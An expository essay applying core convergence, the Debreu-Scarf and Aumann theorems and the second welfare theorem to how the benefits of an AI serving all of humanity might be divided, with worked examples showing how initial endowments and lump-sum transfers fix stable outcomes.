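# Initial endowments and coalitional stability for an AI that serves all of humanity

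## A shared AI, its principals and the idea of a stable division

Economists call a division of goods stable when no group among those sharing them could do better by leaving with its own resources and dividing those among its members. In game theory, the set of stable divisions is called the core. Several theorems show that in economies with very many small participants, the core contains only the divisions a competitive market would produce. An AI that serves all of humanity needs a rule for sharing its benefits or control over it, and a rule that no group could profitably reject is appealing because it looks about as neutral as possible. But the theorems take as given who owns what before any agreement, and people dispute who owns what in the case of AI.

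Suppose that one AI system, or one pool of AI capacity, is to serve about eight billion people. A principal is any person or group whose wishes or interests the AI should serve. Nobody runs such an arrangement today, though OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* already reports users in 180 countries and territories. Some principals could refuse to join. A country with its own data centres could build a rival system, several states could pool theirs, and a population whose electricity the shared system needs could withhold it. People who draft treaties take such refusals into account. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes offering states behind the frontier a share in AI resources and technologies to induce them to take part. It also describes a certification scheme under which member states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified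 states, so how well a state could do outside the arrangement depends partly on the rules the others adopt.

### What there is to divide

Sharing such a system could mean sharing its services, the computing time it runs on, the income it earns, or influence over its goals. Services and computing time can be divided into units. At a summit in March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman described a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", as they buy electricity. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reports that he has also floated "universal basic compute", in which everybody gets a slice of a future model's computing time to use, resell or donate. TechSpot quotes him wondering whether the future looks more like this than like a universal basic income. Income is even easier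 to split. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give US sovereign funds five per cent of their equity. That plan covers one country, and dividing the same income among eight billion people would be far harder politically, but it would still be a division of income.

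In all these cases, one principal's share is separate from another's. If one person uses an hour of computing time, nobody else can use that hour, and two people can hold very different amounts.

An AI's goals can't be divided among the people it serves. If it refuses to help design pathogens, it refuses everyone, and if it trades economic growth against the climate at some rate, everyone lives with the result. Each person can have one vote on the policy, but the resulting policy applies to everyone. Personalisation is a partial exception, since tone or style could differ from user to user. Still, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), which looks for a single policy to serve a population whose preferences differ, points out that a universal policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

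Any division into private shares is also a choice among common outcomes, with each complete list of who gets what counted as one outcome. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) uses this to show that the allocation of public goods strictly generalises the allocation of divisible private goods. A choice of common policy cannot be treated as a division into private shares, because the policy cannot be split up among people. The classical theorems are about private shares, and the convergence they describe can fail for a common policy.

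### Endowments, blocking and the core

Let there be $n$ principals and $L$ kinds of divisible good. Principal $i$'s endowment $\omega_i$ is a list of $L$ quantities, zero or more of each good: what one counts that principal as holding before any agreement. A division $x$ gives each principal a bundle $x_i$, and it is feasible if the bundles add up to what there is:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i$$

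A coalition $S$ is any group of principals, from one person to everyone. There are $2^n - 1$ of them, as Boyd (2022), in *The Edgeworth Conjecture*, counts, which makes seven for three principals and a number with some 2.4 billion digits for eight billion. A coalition blocks $x$ if it can find new bundles $x'_i$ for its members such that

$$\sum_{i \in S} x'_i = \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i \quad \text{and every } i \in S \text{ prefers } x'_i \text{ to } x_i.$$

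A coalition can block a division if its members can create an alternative from their own endowments and all of them want it. Aumann (1964) writes in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* that a blocking coalition acts "by its own efforts alone", meaning that its members exchange only what they hold, as if the other traders were not present. The core is the set of feasible divisions that no coalition can block.

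Pareto efficiency, a weaker requirement than the core, means that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Aumann notes that this is the core's condition applied only to the coalition of all players. (The two tests differ slightly because blocking requires every member to gain, but the difference disappears under the usual assumptions about preferences.) A single person also counts as a coalition and can block, so no division in the core leaves anyone worse off than if they had kept their endowment. Boyd points out a contrast that matters a good deal for AI. Individual endowments don't affect whether a division is Pareto efficient, since only their total counts, but they determine which trades a coalition can make and so shape the core.

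A competitive equilibrium consists of a list of prices $p$, one for each good, and a feasible division $x$. Each principal's budget is the value of their endowment at these prices, $p \cdot \omega_i$. Their bundle must be affordable, $p \cdot x_i \le p \cdot \omega_i$, and any bundle they would prefer must cost more than their budget. Since the division is feasible, supply equals demand for every good.

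A small example shows how blocking works. It has three principals, A, B and C, and two goods: hours on AI chips and units of electricity to run them. A chip-hour is useless without a unit of electricity, and vice versa, so each principal values a bundle at the smaller of its two quantities. A starts with 2 chip-hours and no electricity. B and C each start with 2 units of electricity and no chip-hours. Under a proposal to split both goods equally, each principal would get 2/3 of a chip-hour and 4/3 units of electricity, a bundle worth 2/3.

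A and B can block this division. Together they hold 2 chip-hours and 2 units of electricity, so each can have 1 chip-hour and 1 unit of electricity, a bundle worth 1. C is left with electricity but no chip-hours. C can then undercut B by offering A the same partnership and accepting a smaller share for itself. B and C can keep undercutting each other until A has the whole value of 2 and they have nothing, which is the only outcome in the core.

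Now credit each principal with a third of the chip-hours at the start and leave the electricity where it was. A and B together command only 4/3 chip-hours, enough for 2/3 each, which equal shares already give them. No other coalition does better, so equal shares are now in the core. The goods, the people and what they want are the same as before. (These preferences are too crude for the theorems that follow, which assume that people always want more of every good, but blocking works in the same way.)

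### From Edgeworth's conjecture to a continuum of traders

With two or three people the core is often large. Two traders who each hold something the other wants can settle on many different terms, from those that give one of them nearly all the gain to those that favour the other, and no coalition can upset any of them. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth studied this indeterminacy in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He imagined people who keep making provisional contracts and breaking them for better ones, and concluded that competition narrows the range of final settlements as more people take part. HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture* quotes his conclusion and restates it in modern terms as the claim that the core is larger than the set of competitive equilibria when there are finitely many traders and equal to it when there are infinitely many.

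Edgeworth did much of the proof himself for two goods and two types of trader, by adding identical copies of each type. On the HET Website's reading, he thought that people never take prices as given, and that haggling among enough of them leads to the same result as a price system would. For a shared AI, this means the market-like result doesn't need a marketplace, only principals who are free to form coalitions.

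Work on the subject then progressed slowly. Martin Shubik returned to Edgeworth's two-type markets in the 1950s, and Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley named the core while studying abstract games. According to a recollection in HET Website's *The Continuum Economy*, Herbert Scarf presented a model with an infinite sequence of traders divided into a finite number of types at a Princeton conference in summer 1961. Debreu (1961) had taken up the model in *On a Theorem of Scarf* by November of that year, and he and Scarf published their joint limit theorem in 1963.

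The Debreu-Scarf theorem concerns a finite economy in which each person is replaced with $R$ copies who have the same endowment and preferences. It applies when preferences are continuous, more is better, and people prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either bundle alone. Copies of the same person must then receive the same bundle in the core, so the cores of economies of different sizes can be compared. A division stays in the core for every $R$ exactly when it is a competitive equilibrium from the given endowments. For any other division, a blocking coalition appears at some number of copies, and the proof constructs that coalition.

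The theorem needs many copies of each type of person, which is an awkward way to describe humanity. Aumann objected that real traders cannot be expected to share the same holdings and tastes in such numbers. He replaced the copies with a continuum, one trader for each point on the line from 0 to 1, so that no individual has any weight and everyone may differ from everyone else. In this model the core and the set of competitive equilibria coincide exactly, and he could drop the assumption about mixtures. For any finite number of traders, including eight billion, the theorem as he proved it is only an idealisation, like treating a fluid as continuous in physics. His 1964 proof also did not establish that either set contains anything, which he left to a further paper. For finite exchange economies, competitive equilibria were already known to exist under suitable assumptions, and the core contains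 them (*Stronger core results with multidimensional prices*, 2026). The same paper also proves a limit result of this type for one-sided matching markets with endowments, in which items are assigned to people who already hold some.

### Why a market looks like the only stable rule

With eight billion principals, each person is a tiny part of the whole, and there are more possible coalitions than anyone could list. Suppose the designers of the shared AI choose a division far from every competitive equilibrium, perhaps because they find it kinder or simpler. By core convergence, some group could then take its endowments elsewhere and make all its members better off. Only divisions close to a competitive equilibrium avoid this. The designers could compute such a division without running a market. They would record what each principal holds, find prices that balance supply and demand, and give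 everyone the best bundle their holdings can buy. The definition of the core includes neither prices nor any view about justice, so the conclusion does not seem to depend on a preference for markets.

The argument works only if every participant is small. Aumann warned that his results do not apply where some participants are individually significant, and gave General Motors as his example. A few firms and states that own most of the world's AI chips would be a similar case.

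The result also requires an exchange economy, in which people arrive with goods, trade them and consume them. Aumann confined his paper to such economies and only presumed that the result would extend to production. Debreu and Scarf's original theorem had the same limit. Boyd presents a later version with production, but it assumes constant returns to scale and lets every coalition use the common technology freely. For AI, that would mean any group that left could build an equally good system in proportion to its resources, which is a strong assumption about frontier models. Applying the theorems to AI services, computing time or income therefore extends them beyond what was proved. Applying them to an AI's target, meaning what the system tries to bring about and for whom, extends them much further, because a target is not a bundle of goods that anyone brings to market.

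Nobody seems to have published that longer extension. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Game theory work on AI alignment with diverse AI systems*, a user asked whether anyone had seriously modelled alignment with billions of individuals and millions of groups, and whether a Pareto-efficient equilibrium among them was possible. A reply pointed to organisations that work on multi-agent systems. Other papers use parts of the theory for different purposes. *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (2026) applies equilibrium and welfare theorems to AI agents, but the agents are the producers and a firm that coordinates them is the consumer. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025) proves that approximately core-stable exchanges of data exist under certain conditions on payoffs and costs. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*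 (2023) defines a core for agents who cooperate because their decisions are correlated, and finds that a standard bargaining solution can fall outside it.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) comes closest to an application. It concerns a language model that must write one statement on behalf of a whole group. Its blocking test gives a coalition of $r$ people out of $n$ a fraction $r/n$ of the total probability to spread over possible statements as it likes. The test then computes the largest factor by which the coalition could raise the utility of all its members, and the coalition blocks if this factor is above 1. In a toy model with 81 possible statements, the factor stayed at exactly 1 under the rule that maximises the product of people's utilities, however polarised the group became, while the rule that maximises their sum became easy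 to block.

That is a core for something common to all, which is encouraging, but 81 statements are far from the goals of a system that serves humanity. The researchers also assumed the fraction $r/n$, which amounts to an endowment that gives each person an equal share of probability. If they had given larger shares to whoever paid for the model, other statements would have passed the test.

Many inputs to AI in general could count as part of some principal's endowment $\omega_i$. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), a paper on the point at which governments could tax and share the gains from automation, observes that the value of AI may depend on workers, users, contributors of data and content, public research, compute and energy infrastructure, natural resources and affected communities in many jurisdictions. Their claims overlap, since the same model depends on the firm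 that bought the chips, the country that powers them and the people whose writing it was trained on. The theorems give a set of stable divisions for any such list of endowments, usually a different set for each list, but they don't determine what each principal starts with.

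## How starting holdings fix the outcome as the economy grows

Crediting the chip-hours to different people changed the core of a three-person economy. Changing endowments usually also changes the division that a large economy's core converges to. An example with two types of principal shows how large the difference can be, and the proof of the theorem shows why it happens.

In the example, types A and B are equally numerous. There are two goods, AI service and everything else, and for every pair made up of one A and one B there are 10 units of each. Everybody has the same utility function, in which $q_1$ is the amount of AI service and $q_2$ the amount of everything else:

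$$u(q_1, q_2) = \sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

Each A has the endowment $(9, 5)$ and each B has $(1, 5)$, so the As hold nine tenths of the AI service and half of everything else.

### A single pair

Someone with this utility will give up $q_2/q_1$ units of everything else for one more unit of AI service. If that ratio differs between A and B, both can gain by trading. A Pareto efficient division must therefore give them the same ratio, and since the totals are 10 and 10, each must hold equal amounts of the two goods. So A gets $(t, t)$ and B gets $(10-t, 10-t)$ for some $t$ between 0 and 10, and their utilities are $t$ and $10-t$.

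A and B can form only three coalitions. Together, they cannot improve on an efficient division. A alone can keep $(9,5)$, which is worth $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$, and B alone can keep $(1,5)$, which is worth $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. If A gets $t$ of each good, the core therefore requires $t \ge 6.71$ and $10 - t \ge 2.24$, so $t$ lies between about 6.71 and 7.76.

Edgeworth drew the same picture in *Mathematical Psychics* for Robinson Crusoe, who pays Friday for his labour. At each end of the range of settlements, one of the two men is no better off than he would be with no contract. In the example, the endowments set both ends, which leaves only about one of the ten units to bargain over.

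If both goods have a price of 1, A's endowment is worth 14 and B's is worth 6. People with this utility spend half their budget on each good, so A buys $(7,7)$ and B buys $(3,3)$. These purchases add up to the 10 units available of each good, so the market clears and the competitive equilibrium is at $t = 7$.

### Why copies of the same principal end up equal

Suppose there are $R$ identical pairs. No division that gives one A more than another can be in the core. Border (2006) proves this in *Core of a replica economy* by forming a coalition of the worst-treated member of each type and offering each of them the average bundle their type receives. The coalition can supply these bundles from its own holdings, because the averages add up to $1/R$ of all the goods in the economy, which is exactly what one member of each type brings. Any member whose type was treated unequally prefers the average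 to their original bundle. If another type was treated equally, its member's bundle is unchanged, so a member who has gained can give them a small amount, leaving everyone in the coalition better off.

Suppose there are two pairs, and one A gets $(8,8)$, the other A gets $(6,6)$, and each B gets $(3,3)$. The poorer A and either B have starting holdings that total $(10,10)$. If they leave the group, they can split this into $(6.9, 6.9)$ for A and $(3.1, 3.1)$ for B, and both gain.

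Equal treatment arises because a badly treated A will accept less to join a new coalition than a well treated A would, not because fairness was assumed. It protects only principals with the same endowment and the same preferences, and doesn't determine how the As fare compared with the Bs. The result also requires people to strictly prefer a mixture of two equally valued bundles to either bundle alone. *The Edgeworth Conjecture* gives an example in which people are indifferent to mixing, and copies of one type receive different bundles in the core, though they all value their bundles equally.

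Because of equal treatment, the single number $t$ still describes every core division, however many pairs there are.

### New coalitions in a larger economy

With $R$ pairs, a coalition can contain $m$ As and $n$ Bs for any $m$ and $n$ up to $R$. Its members together hold $(9m+n,\ 5m+5n)$. If each of them takes the two goods in the same proportion as the coalition's total, their utilities add up to the square root of the product of the two totals, which is the largest sum they can reach, and they can split that sum in any way they like. So the coalition blocks $t$ when

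$$m\,t + n\,(10-t) < \sqrt{(9m+n)(5m+5n)}$$

The division $t = 7.5$ is in the core of a single pair, but with two pairs, one A and two Bs can do better by forming a coalition, which holds $(11, 15)$. Their total utility rises from $7.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 12.5$ to as much as $\sqrt{165} \approx 12.85$. For example, the A can take $(6.5, 9)$, for a utility of about 7.65, and each B can take $(2.25, 3)$, for about 2.60. These bundles add up to $(11, 15)$, and all three gain, while the other A is left with $(9, 5)$.

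The A in the coalition accepts a lower price in order to sell more. At $t = 7.5$, each A sells 1.5 units of AI service for 2.5 units of everything else, a price of about 1.67. The A in the coalition sells 2.5 units at a price of 1.6. A single B would not buy that much, so this deal was impossible with only one A and one B.

Coalitions with more As than Bs block low values of $t$ in the same way. For any $R$, the coalition that sets the lower limit on $t$ consists of everyone except one B, and the coalition that sets the upper limit consists of everyone except one A. Putting $m = R$ and $n = R-1$ into the blocking condition, and then $m = R-1$ and $n = R$, gives

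$$\sqrt{(10R-3)^2 - 4} - (10R - 10) \ \le\ t\ \le\ 10R - \sqrt{(10R-7)^2 - 4}$$

| Number of pairs | Lowest $t$ in the core | Highest $t$ in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.708 | 7.764 |
| 2 | 6.882 | 7.155 |
| 3 | 6.926 | 7.087 |
| 10 | 6.979 | 7.022 |
| 100 | 6.998 | 7.002 |

In a large economy, a B who receives noticeably more than 3 of each good gets more than they add, so everyone else would do better without them. The same is true of an A who receives more than 7.

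The core can only shrink as pairs join, since every coalition that was possible before is still possible. An exercise in *Chapter 5, General Equilibrium*, teaching material hosted by Vassar College, uses the same kind of coalition, with $r$ people of one type and $r-1$ of the other. The width of the core here is roughly proportional to $1/R$. In *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, Debreu (1975) reports the same rate for a broad class of economies.

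### Where the endowments enter the proof

The general proof doesn't depend on a formula for utility. It works with net trades, that is, lists of what a person gives up (negative numbers) and receives (positive numbers). Let $\bar x_i$ be the bundle that a proposed division gives to type $i$, and write $\succ_i$ for "type $i$ prefers". For each type, collect all the net trades that would take its members from their endowment to something better than the proposal:

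$$P_i = \{\, z : \omega_i + z \succ_i \bar x_i \,\}$$

At $t = 7.5$, the set $P_A$ includes $(-2.5, +4)$ and the set $P_B$ includes $(+1.25, -2)$. These are the trades that the blocking coalition made. One third of A's trade plus two thirds of B's is exactly zero:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5,\ 4) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1.25,\ -2) = (0, 0)$$

Any weighted average of this kind that equals zero can be used to construct a blocking coalition. The weights are the proportions in which the types must join, here one A to two Bs. Because the average is zero, members receive only what other members give up, so the coalition needs nothing from outside. This is the condition that a coalition's new bundles must sum to its own endowments, stated in terms of trades.

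People come only in whole numbers, though, so a weight of 0.4137 would take thousands of copies to match, and no number of copies can match an irrational weight exactly. Border replaces the weights with nearby fractions that leave a little of every good over for the members to share. Starr (2010), in *Lecture Notes for February 22*, rounds the number of members of each type up to a whole number and scales each person's trade down to compensate. With enough copies, the rounding is small enough that the reduced trade still improves on the proposal. Replication creates new blocking coalitions because more copies of each person allow finer proportions.

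Now suppose that no coalition can block the proposal, however many copies there are. Then no weighted average of improving trades equals zero. The set $P$ of all such averages is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its own members, and zero lies outside it. A standard theorem of geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem, says that one can draw a flat boundary through zero (a line when there are two goods, a plane when there are three) with all of $P$ on one side. The direction perpendicular to the boundary gives a list of numbers $p$, not all zero, such that

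$$p \cdot z \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } P$$

These numbers are the prices.

The budget equation takes two more steps. Any bundle that type $i$ prefers to $\bar x_i$ is the endowment plus an improving trade, so it costs at least $p \cdot \omega_i$. Since people always want more, some preferred bundles lie as close to $\bar x_i$ as one likes, and therefore $\bar x_i$ itself costs at least $p \cdot \omega_i$. But the bundles and the endowments add up to the same totals and so have the same total value. If nobody's bundle is worth less than their endowment, nobody's can be worth more either:

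$$p \cdot \bar x_i = p \cdot \omega_i \quad \text{for every type } i$$

So a division that survives every coalition gives each principal a bundle worth exactly what they started with.

The argument so far shows only that the bundles a person prefers cost at least as much as their budget, while a competitive equilibrium requires them to cost more. Border stops at the weaker result, called a quasi-equilibrium. Starr reaches the stronger one by assuming that everyone starts with some of every good. That is a strange assumption for a shared AI, because most people own no AI chips. Aumann's model with a continuum of traders doesn't need it and requires only that somebody holds each good.

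In the example, no coalition of any size blocks $t = 7$. An A prefers a bundle to $(7,7)$ only if the product of its two quantities is above 49, and two positive numbers with a product above 49 add up to more than 14. A B prefers a bundle to $(3,3)$ only if the product is above 9, and then the sum is above 6. At prices of 1 and 1, an A's endowment is worth 14 and a B's is worth 6, so any bundle that either would prefer is worth more than their endowment. A coalition that made all its members better off would therefore need goods worth more than its members' combined endowments, which is impossible.

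The endowment is the point from which the proof measures every trade. If $\omega_i$ changes, the whole set $P_i$ shifts, and different proposals survive.

### The same economy with equal endowments

If every A and every B instead starts with $(5,5)$, the people, tastes and totals stay the same. The only difference is that four units of AI service in each pair belong to B instead of A, a change that a lump-sum transfer would make.

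The efficient divisions are the same as before, but A and B can now each reach a utility of 5 alone. The core therefore requires both $t \ge 5$ and $10 - t \ge 5$, which leaves only $t = 5$. Because the core is already a single point with one pair, replication cannot shrink it further. More generally, *‘Pareto, Edgeworth, Walras, Shapley’ Equivalence in a Small Economy* (Angelopoulos, 2024) shows that when preferences are convex and the endowments are already efficient, the core and the competitive equilibria can coincide even among a handful of people.

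Any single B can now block the old division of 7 and 3 by keeping $(5,5)$, which is worth 5 rather than 3. Under the original endowments, any single A could block a division of 5 and 5 by keeping $(9,5)$, which is worth 6.71. If the designers of the shared AI don't know which endowments are right, they can't solve the problem by choosing a division that is stable under both, because the original endowments require $t$ to be at least 6.71 and the new ones require it to be exactly 5.

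### A map from endowments to outcomes

There is nothing special about 7 and 5. In this example the equilibrium prices are 1 and 1 whatever the endowments are, because tastes are identical and the totals equal. If A starts with $(a_1, a_2)$, A's budget is $a_1 + a_2$, and half of it goes on each good. The core therefore converges to

$$t = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2}$$

Any efficient division can be the limit of the core if A's endowments are chosen to add up to $2t$. The simplest choice is the division itself, $(t,t)$ for A and $(10-t, 10-t)$ for B. Even the division that gives A everything is stable if everything counts as A's at the start, because B then brings nothing to any coalition and A alone can keep everything.

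Under the formula, two parties who disagree about exactly what A owns may still agree on the outcome, as long as they agree on what A's endowment is worth at equilibrium prices. Endowments of $(9,5)$, $(8,6)$ and $(4,10)$ all give A 7 units of each good, because each is worth 14. The Vassar exercise starts one type at $(8,2)$, with the same totals, and arrives at 5 and 5, just as $(5,5)$ does. But if one unit of AI service counts as B's instead of A's, A ends up with half a unit less of each good and B with half a unit more.

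Economies with more goods and more varied tastes rarely have such a simple formula, but Debreu treats them in much the same way. He holds fixed how everyone's demand responds to prices and wealth, and represents an economy as a point whose coordinates are all the endowments. Each point has its own equilibrium prices, and there may be more than one equilibrium. Under smoothness conditions, and outside a negligible set of exceptional points, the number of equilibria is finite and each one moves smoothly as the endowments change. Debreu cared about this because otherwise a tiny error in the data could lead to quite different predictions. For a shared AI, it means that small mistakes in recording who holds what would usually do only limited damage. The same assurance doesn't cover larger disagreements, such as whether compute belongs to the firm that bought it or to everyone, because these can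 put two people at points very far apart.

Core convergence does not rank the points on this map. The claim that the division of 7 and 3 is "stable" is incomplete unless it specifies the starting endowments.

### What convergence does establish

Convergence doesn't guarantee that actual bargaining ever reaches a stable division. Nakano (2026), in *Re-examining Edgeworth's "Field of Competition"*, argues that the limit theorem captures only one aspect of Edgeworth's idea of competition, which he saw as a continuing process of recontracting. In Edgeworth's later work on price competition, that process could cycle without settling. Designers who compute a division and offer it to everyone avoid some of this problem, because they don't have to wait for eight billion people to finish bargaining. But they still depend on people judging roughly correctly how they would fare outside the arrangement.

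The theorem does answer a likely suspicion about market-like divisions, that the price system itself might favour some groups. The economist Robert Anderson, who proved one of the most general versions of core convergence, describes the result as a kind of unbiasedness. If nearly every stable division is close to a competitive equilibrium, choosing the equilibrium adds almost nothing to what stability already required, so any advantage one group has over another was already in the endowments.

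As the table shows, choosing the market division for a single pair matters to both A and B, because other stable divisions would give A up to 0.76 more of each good, or B up to 0.29 more. With 100 pairs, no stable division differs from the market one by more than about 0.002, so an A would gain almost nothing if the designers had used another stable rule.

However, Anderson's claim about fairness assumes that the endowments are equitable. On that assumption, a division far from the competitive one treats some group unfairly, because that group could have done better with what was rightfully its own. Someone who thinks AI service should have started out evenly divided can accept the whole proof and still reject 7 and 3. The equilibrium is just as unbiased from $(5,5)$ as from $(9,5)$ and $(1,5)$, so unbiasedness is no reason to prefer either starting point.

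## The second welfare theorem and the transfers it assumes

Someone who thinks the As started with too much AI service can reject 7 and 3 without rejecting markets. According to the second welfare theorem, a competitive market can produce nearly any efficient division if somebody first transfers wealth between people in the right way. The designers of a shared AI could therefore choose a division they find fair, adjust what each principal starts with, and then let the principals trade.

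The adjustment is a lump-sum transfer, meaning a tax or grant whose size the person concerned cannot change by acting or reporting differently. Let $T_i$ be the transfer to principal $i$, negative for anyone who pays. Then $i$ can afford a bundle $x_i$ if

$$p \cdot x_i \le p \cdot \omega_i + T_i, \qquad \text{where } \sum_i T_i = 0$$

The transfers add up to zero because the scheme only moves wealth around.

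### What the theorem requires

The economist Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, proves a general version. Take an economy in which everyone's preferences are convex, continuous and locally non-satiated, the set of possible production plans is convex, and all goods are "relevant". For any efficient division that is not "oligarchic", there are prices at which each person's bundle is the best they could buy for what it costs, and at which each producer's plan earns the highest profit available. In an exchange economy, the transfer that takes principal $i$ to the target $\hat x_i$ is then the difference in value between the target and the endowment:

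$$T_i = p \cdot \hat x_i - p \cdot \omega_i$$

Preferences are convex if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. With eight billion people, this condition matters little. Hammond's example is the car market, where each person either buys a particular model in a given year or doesn't. Among a million consumers, the number bought per head still changes almost smoothly with the price.

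Continuity means that if someone prefers one bundle to another, they still prefer it after a small enough change to either. It excludes people who would prefer even a tiny extra amount of one good to any amount of another. Local non-satiation means that close to every bundle there is a better one, so nobody leaves money unspent.

The condition on production is harder to accept for AI. It requires that any mixture of two possible production plans also be possible, and fixed costs violate this. Hammond describes a firm that must use a minimum amount of an input before it can make anything. Everyone may be best off if the firm operates, but at the prices that go with that plan it makes a loss and would rather shut down. Similarly, the developer of a frontier model pays for training before it serves the first user. Hammond mentions that more than a few silicon chip plants in the whole world may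 be inefficient. His remedy is to make the firm bear the fixed cost and to subsidise it, which amounts to direct control. The theorem therefore suits an AI that already exists, with only its capacity left to divide, better than one that somebody still has to build.

A good is relevant if the economy could absorb a little more of it from outside and could also give up a little. This condition excludes goods that nobody could ever trade.

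### Oligarchic divisions

Hammond calls a group an oligarchy if it already has so much that no reallocation, even one that gave it everything outsiders own, could make all its members better off. His theorem excludes divisions that contain such a group.

An AI version of his example shows what can go wrong. An owner holds all the AI service and wants nothing else. An outsider holds everything else and would like some AI service. For the outsider's tastes, one can use a utility function from Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, where it illustrates a difficulty that Kenneth Arrow discovered. With $q_1$ again standing for AI service and $q_2$ for everything else, it is

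$$u(q_1, q_2) = q_2 + \sqrt{q_1}$$

Leaving both with what they hold is efficient, because any AI service the outsider gains is a loss to the owner, and the outsider has nothing the owner wants in return. But no prices support this division. If both goods have a positive price, the outsider wants to trade a little of everything else for AI service, since the first small amount is worth far more to the outsider than it costs. If everything else is free, the outsider demands an unlimited amount of it, and if AI service is free, both demand an unlimited amount of that.

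The theorem excludes all oligarchic divisions as a precaution, but prices can support some of them. In the two-type example, giving everything to the As is oligarchic, yet prices of 1 and 1 support it, because a B with an empty budget can buy nothing. The exclusion matters when a group that controls an important good has no use for anything the rest could sell it.

### More than one equilibrium

A fixed distribution of wealth usually allows only a finite number of equilibria, but the efficient divisions among $n$ people typically vary in $n-1$ independent directions, or almost eight billion for humanity. A market that starts from the existing endowments will therefore almost certainly not reach a given efficient division, so the designers need a transfer to reach it.

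Hammond warns that even the right transfer may not lead to the target equilibrium, because the same distribution of wealth can be compatible with several equilibria. Some can be much less desirable than the target, and the target may be less stable than they are. The two-type example has only one equilibrium, but an economy with thousands of goods may have more.

The designers could avoid this difficulty by giving everyone exactly their target bundle at the start. If the target is efficient, no trade could help some people without hurting others, and nobody would accept a trade that left them worse off. But the designers would have to work out eight billion bundles themselves, and the theorem's main attraction was that the market would do this for them.

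### A transfer of 4 and the right to leave

At prices of 1 and 1, an A's endowment is worth 14 and a B's is worth 6. A transfer worth 4 from each A to each B gives everyone a budget of 10, which buys 5 units of each good.

An A can pay in either good. If each A pays 4 units of AI service, everyone holds $(5,5)$ and nobody needs to trade. If each A pays 4 units of everything else, each A holds $(9,1)$ and each B holds $(1,9)$, and they trade 4 units for 4 to reach the same point. Hammond treats this kind of outcome as a competitive equilibrium with equal budgets. He notes that in an exchange economy it is the same as the ordinary equilibrium when everyone starts with an equal share of the total.

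But an A who may still leave with $(9,5)$, worth about 6.71, can block 5 and 5 without any partners, as before. Trade without a transfer would give an A 7, so an A who leaves and deals with no one loses only 0.29. In an economy with one A and one B, the A will therefore give up at most 0.58 in a transfer, which leaves a budget of 13.42 and a utility of 6.71.

In larger economies, As and Bs can leave together and go on trading with each other, so the limit is lower. The lowest stable values of $t$ from the previous section give the largest transfer that no coalition will block if everyone can leave with their original endowment:

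| Number of pairs | Largest stable transfer from each A to each B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.004 |

At any larger transfer, everybody except one B can gain by leaving. This coalition has one fewer recipient to support, so it can give its own Bs slightly more and still leave the As better off. With enough principals, core convergence therefore makes even a tiny transfer unstable, as long as the original endowments determine what people may take with them.

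A transfer of 4 can be sustained only if it also changes what a coalition may take. If an A must hand over 4 units of AI service before leaving, they leave with $(5,5)$, which is worth 5, and gain nothing. Thomson (2012), in *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, distinguishes several rules for what people take when they withdraw. When people own their resources privately, someone who withdraws takes their own endowment. When a group has equal rights over a common stock, someone who withdraws may either give up their claim or take an equal share. In the example, an A who withdraws gets 6.71 by taking their endowment, 0 by giving up their claim, and 5 by taking an equal share. A transfer of 4 cannot be sustained under the first rule, while the other two give an A no reason to withdraw on their own because of it.

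### Traits people can hide

Even if everyone accepts the transfer in principle, somebody still has to calculate it. The textbook chapter *Optimality and Comparability* explains that a planner needs to know people's preferences to find the efficient divisions and predict which equilibrium will follow, and the value of each person's endowment to set the tax. *Asymmetric Information and Income Redistribution* (2003) attributes much of the gap between the theorem and the experience of real governments to the theorem's assumption that the government has full information about people's innate characteristics.

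The most important endowment for most people is their ability to earn, and they can hide it. The textbook chapter illustrates the problem with a model by the economist James Mirrlees, in which half the population has high ability and half has low ability. To put numbers on it, suppose that a skilled person produces 2 units of goods per hour and an unskilled person produces 1. Everyone's utility from consuming $c$ and working $h$ hours is

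$$\ln c - \frac{h^2}{20}$$

Suppose the planner wants to maximize the sum of utilities. An extra unit of consumption is worth most to whoever has least, so skilled and unskilled people should consume the same amount. An hour of skilled work produces more, so skilled people should work longer. A lump-sum tax of 3 on each skilled person, paid to an unskilled person, has exactly these effects.

| | Hours | Output | Transfer | Consumption | Utility |
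|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled person | 2 | 2 | +3 | 5 | 1.41 |
| Skilled person who is honest | 4 | 8 | −3 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Skilled person who pretends | 1 | 2 | +3 | 5 | 1.56 |

If the planner can see what people earn but not how able they are, a skilled person can work for one hour, earn 2 as an unskilled person does, and collect the grant. The skilled person then consumes as much as before while working three fewer hours. If every skilled person does this, each pair of one skilled and one unskilled person produces 4 units but is owed 10 under the scheme.

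The textbook chapter presents Hammond's theorem that optimal lump-sum redistribution in a large economy always gives someone a reason to lie. If people's wealth after redistribution depends on what they report about themselves, everyone will report whatever gives them the most wealth at the going prices. *Allocation Mechanisms, Incentives, and Endemic Institutional Externalities* (Hammond 2018) describes the same problem with compensating people fully for their losses from a reform, since they exaggerate how much they need. A shared AI that promised to compensate everyone who lost from its arrival would invite exaggerated claims from eight billion people and their governments.

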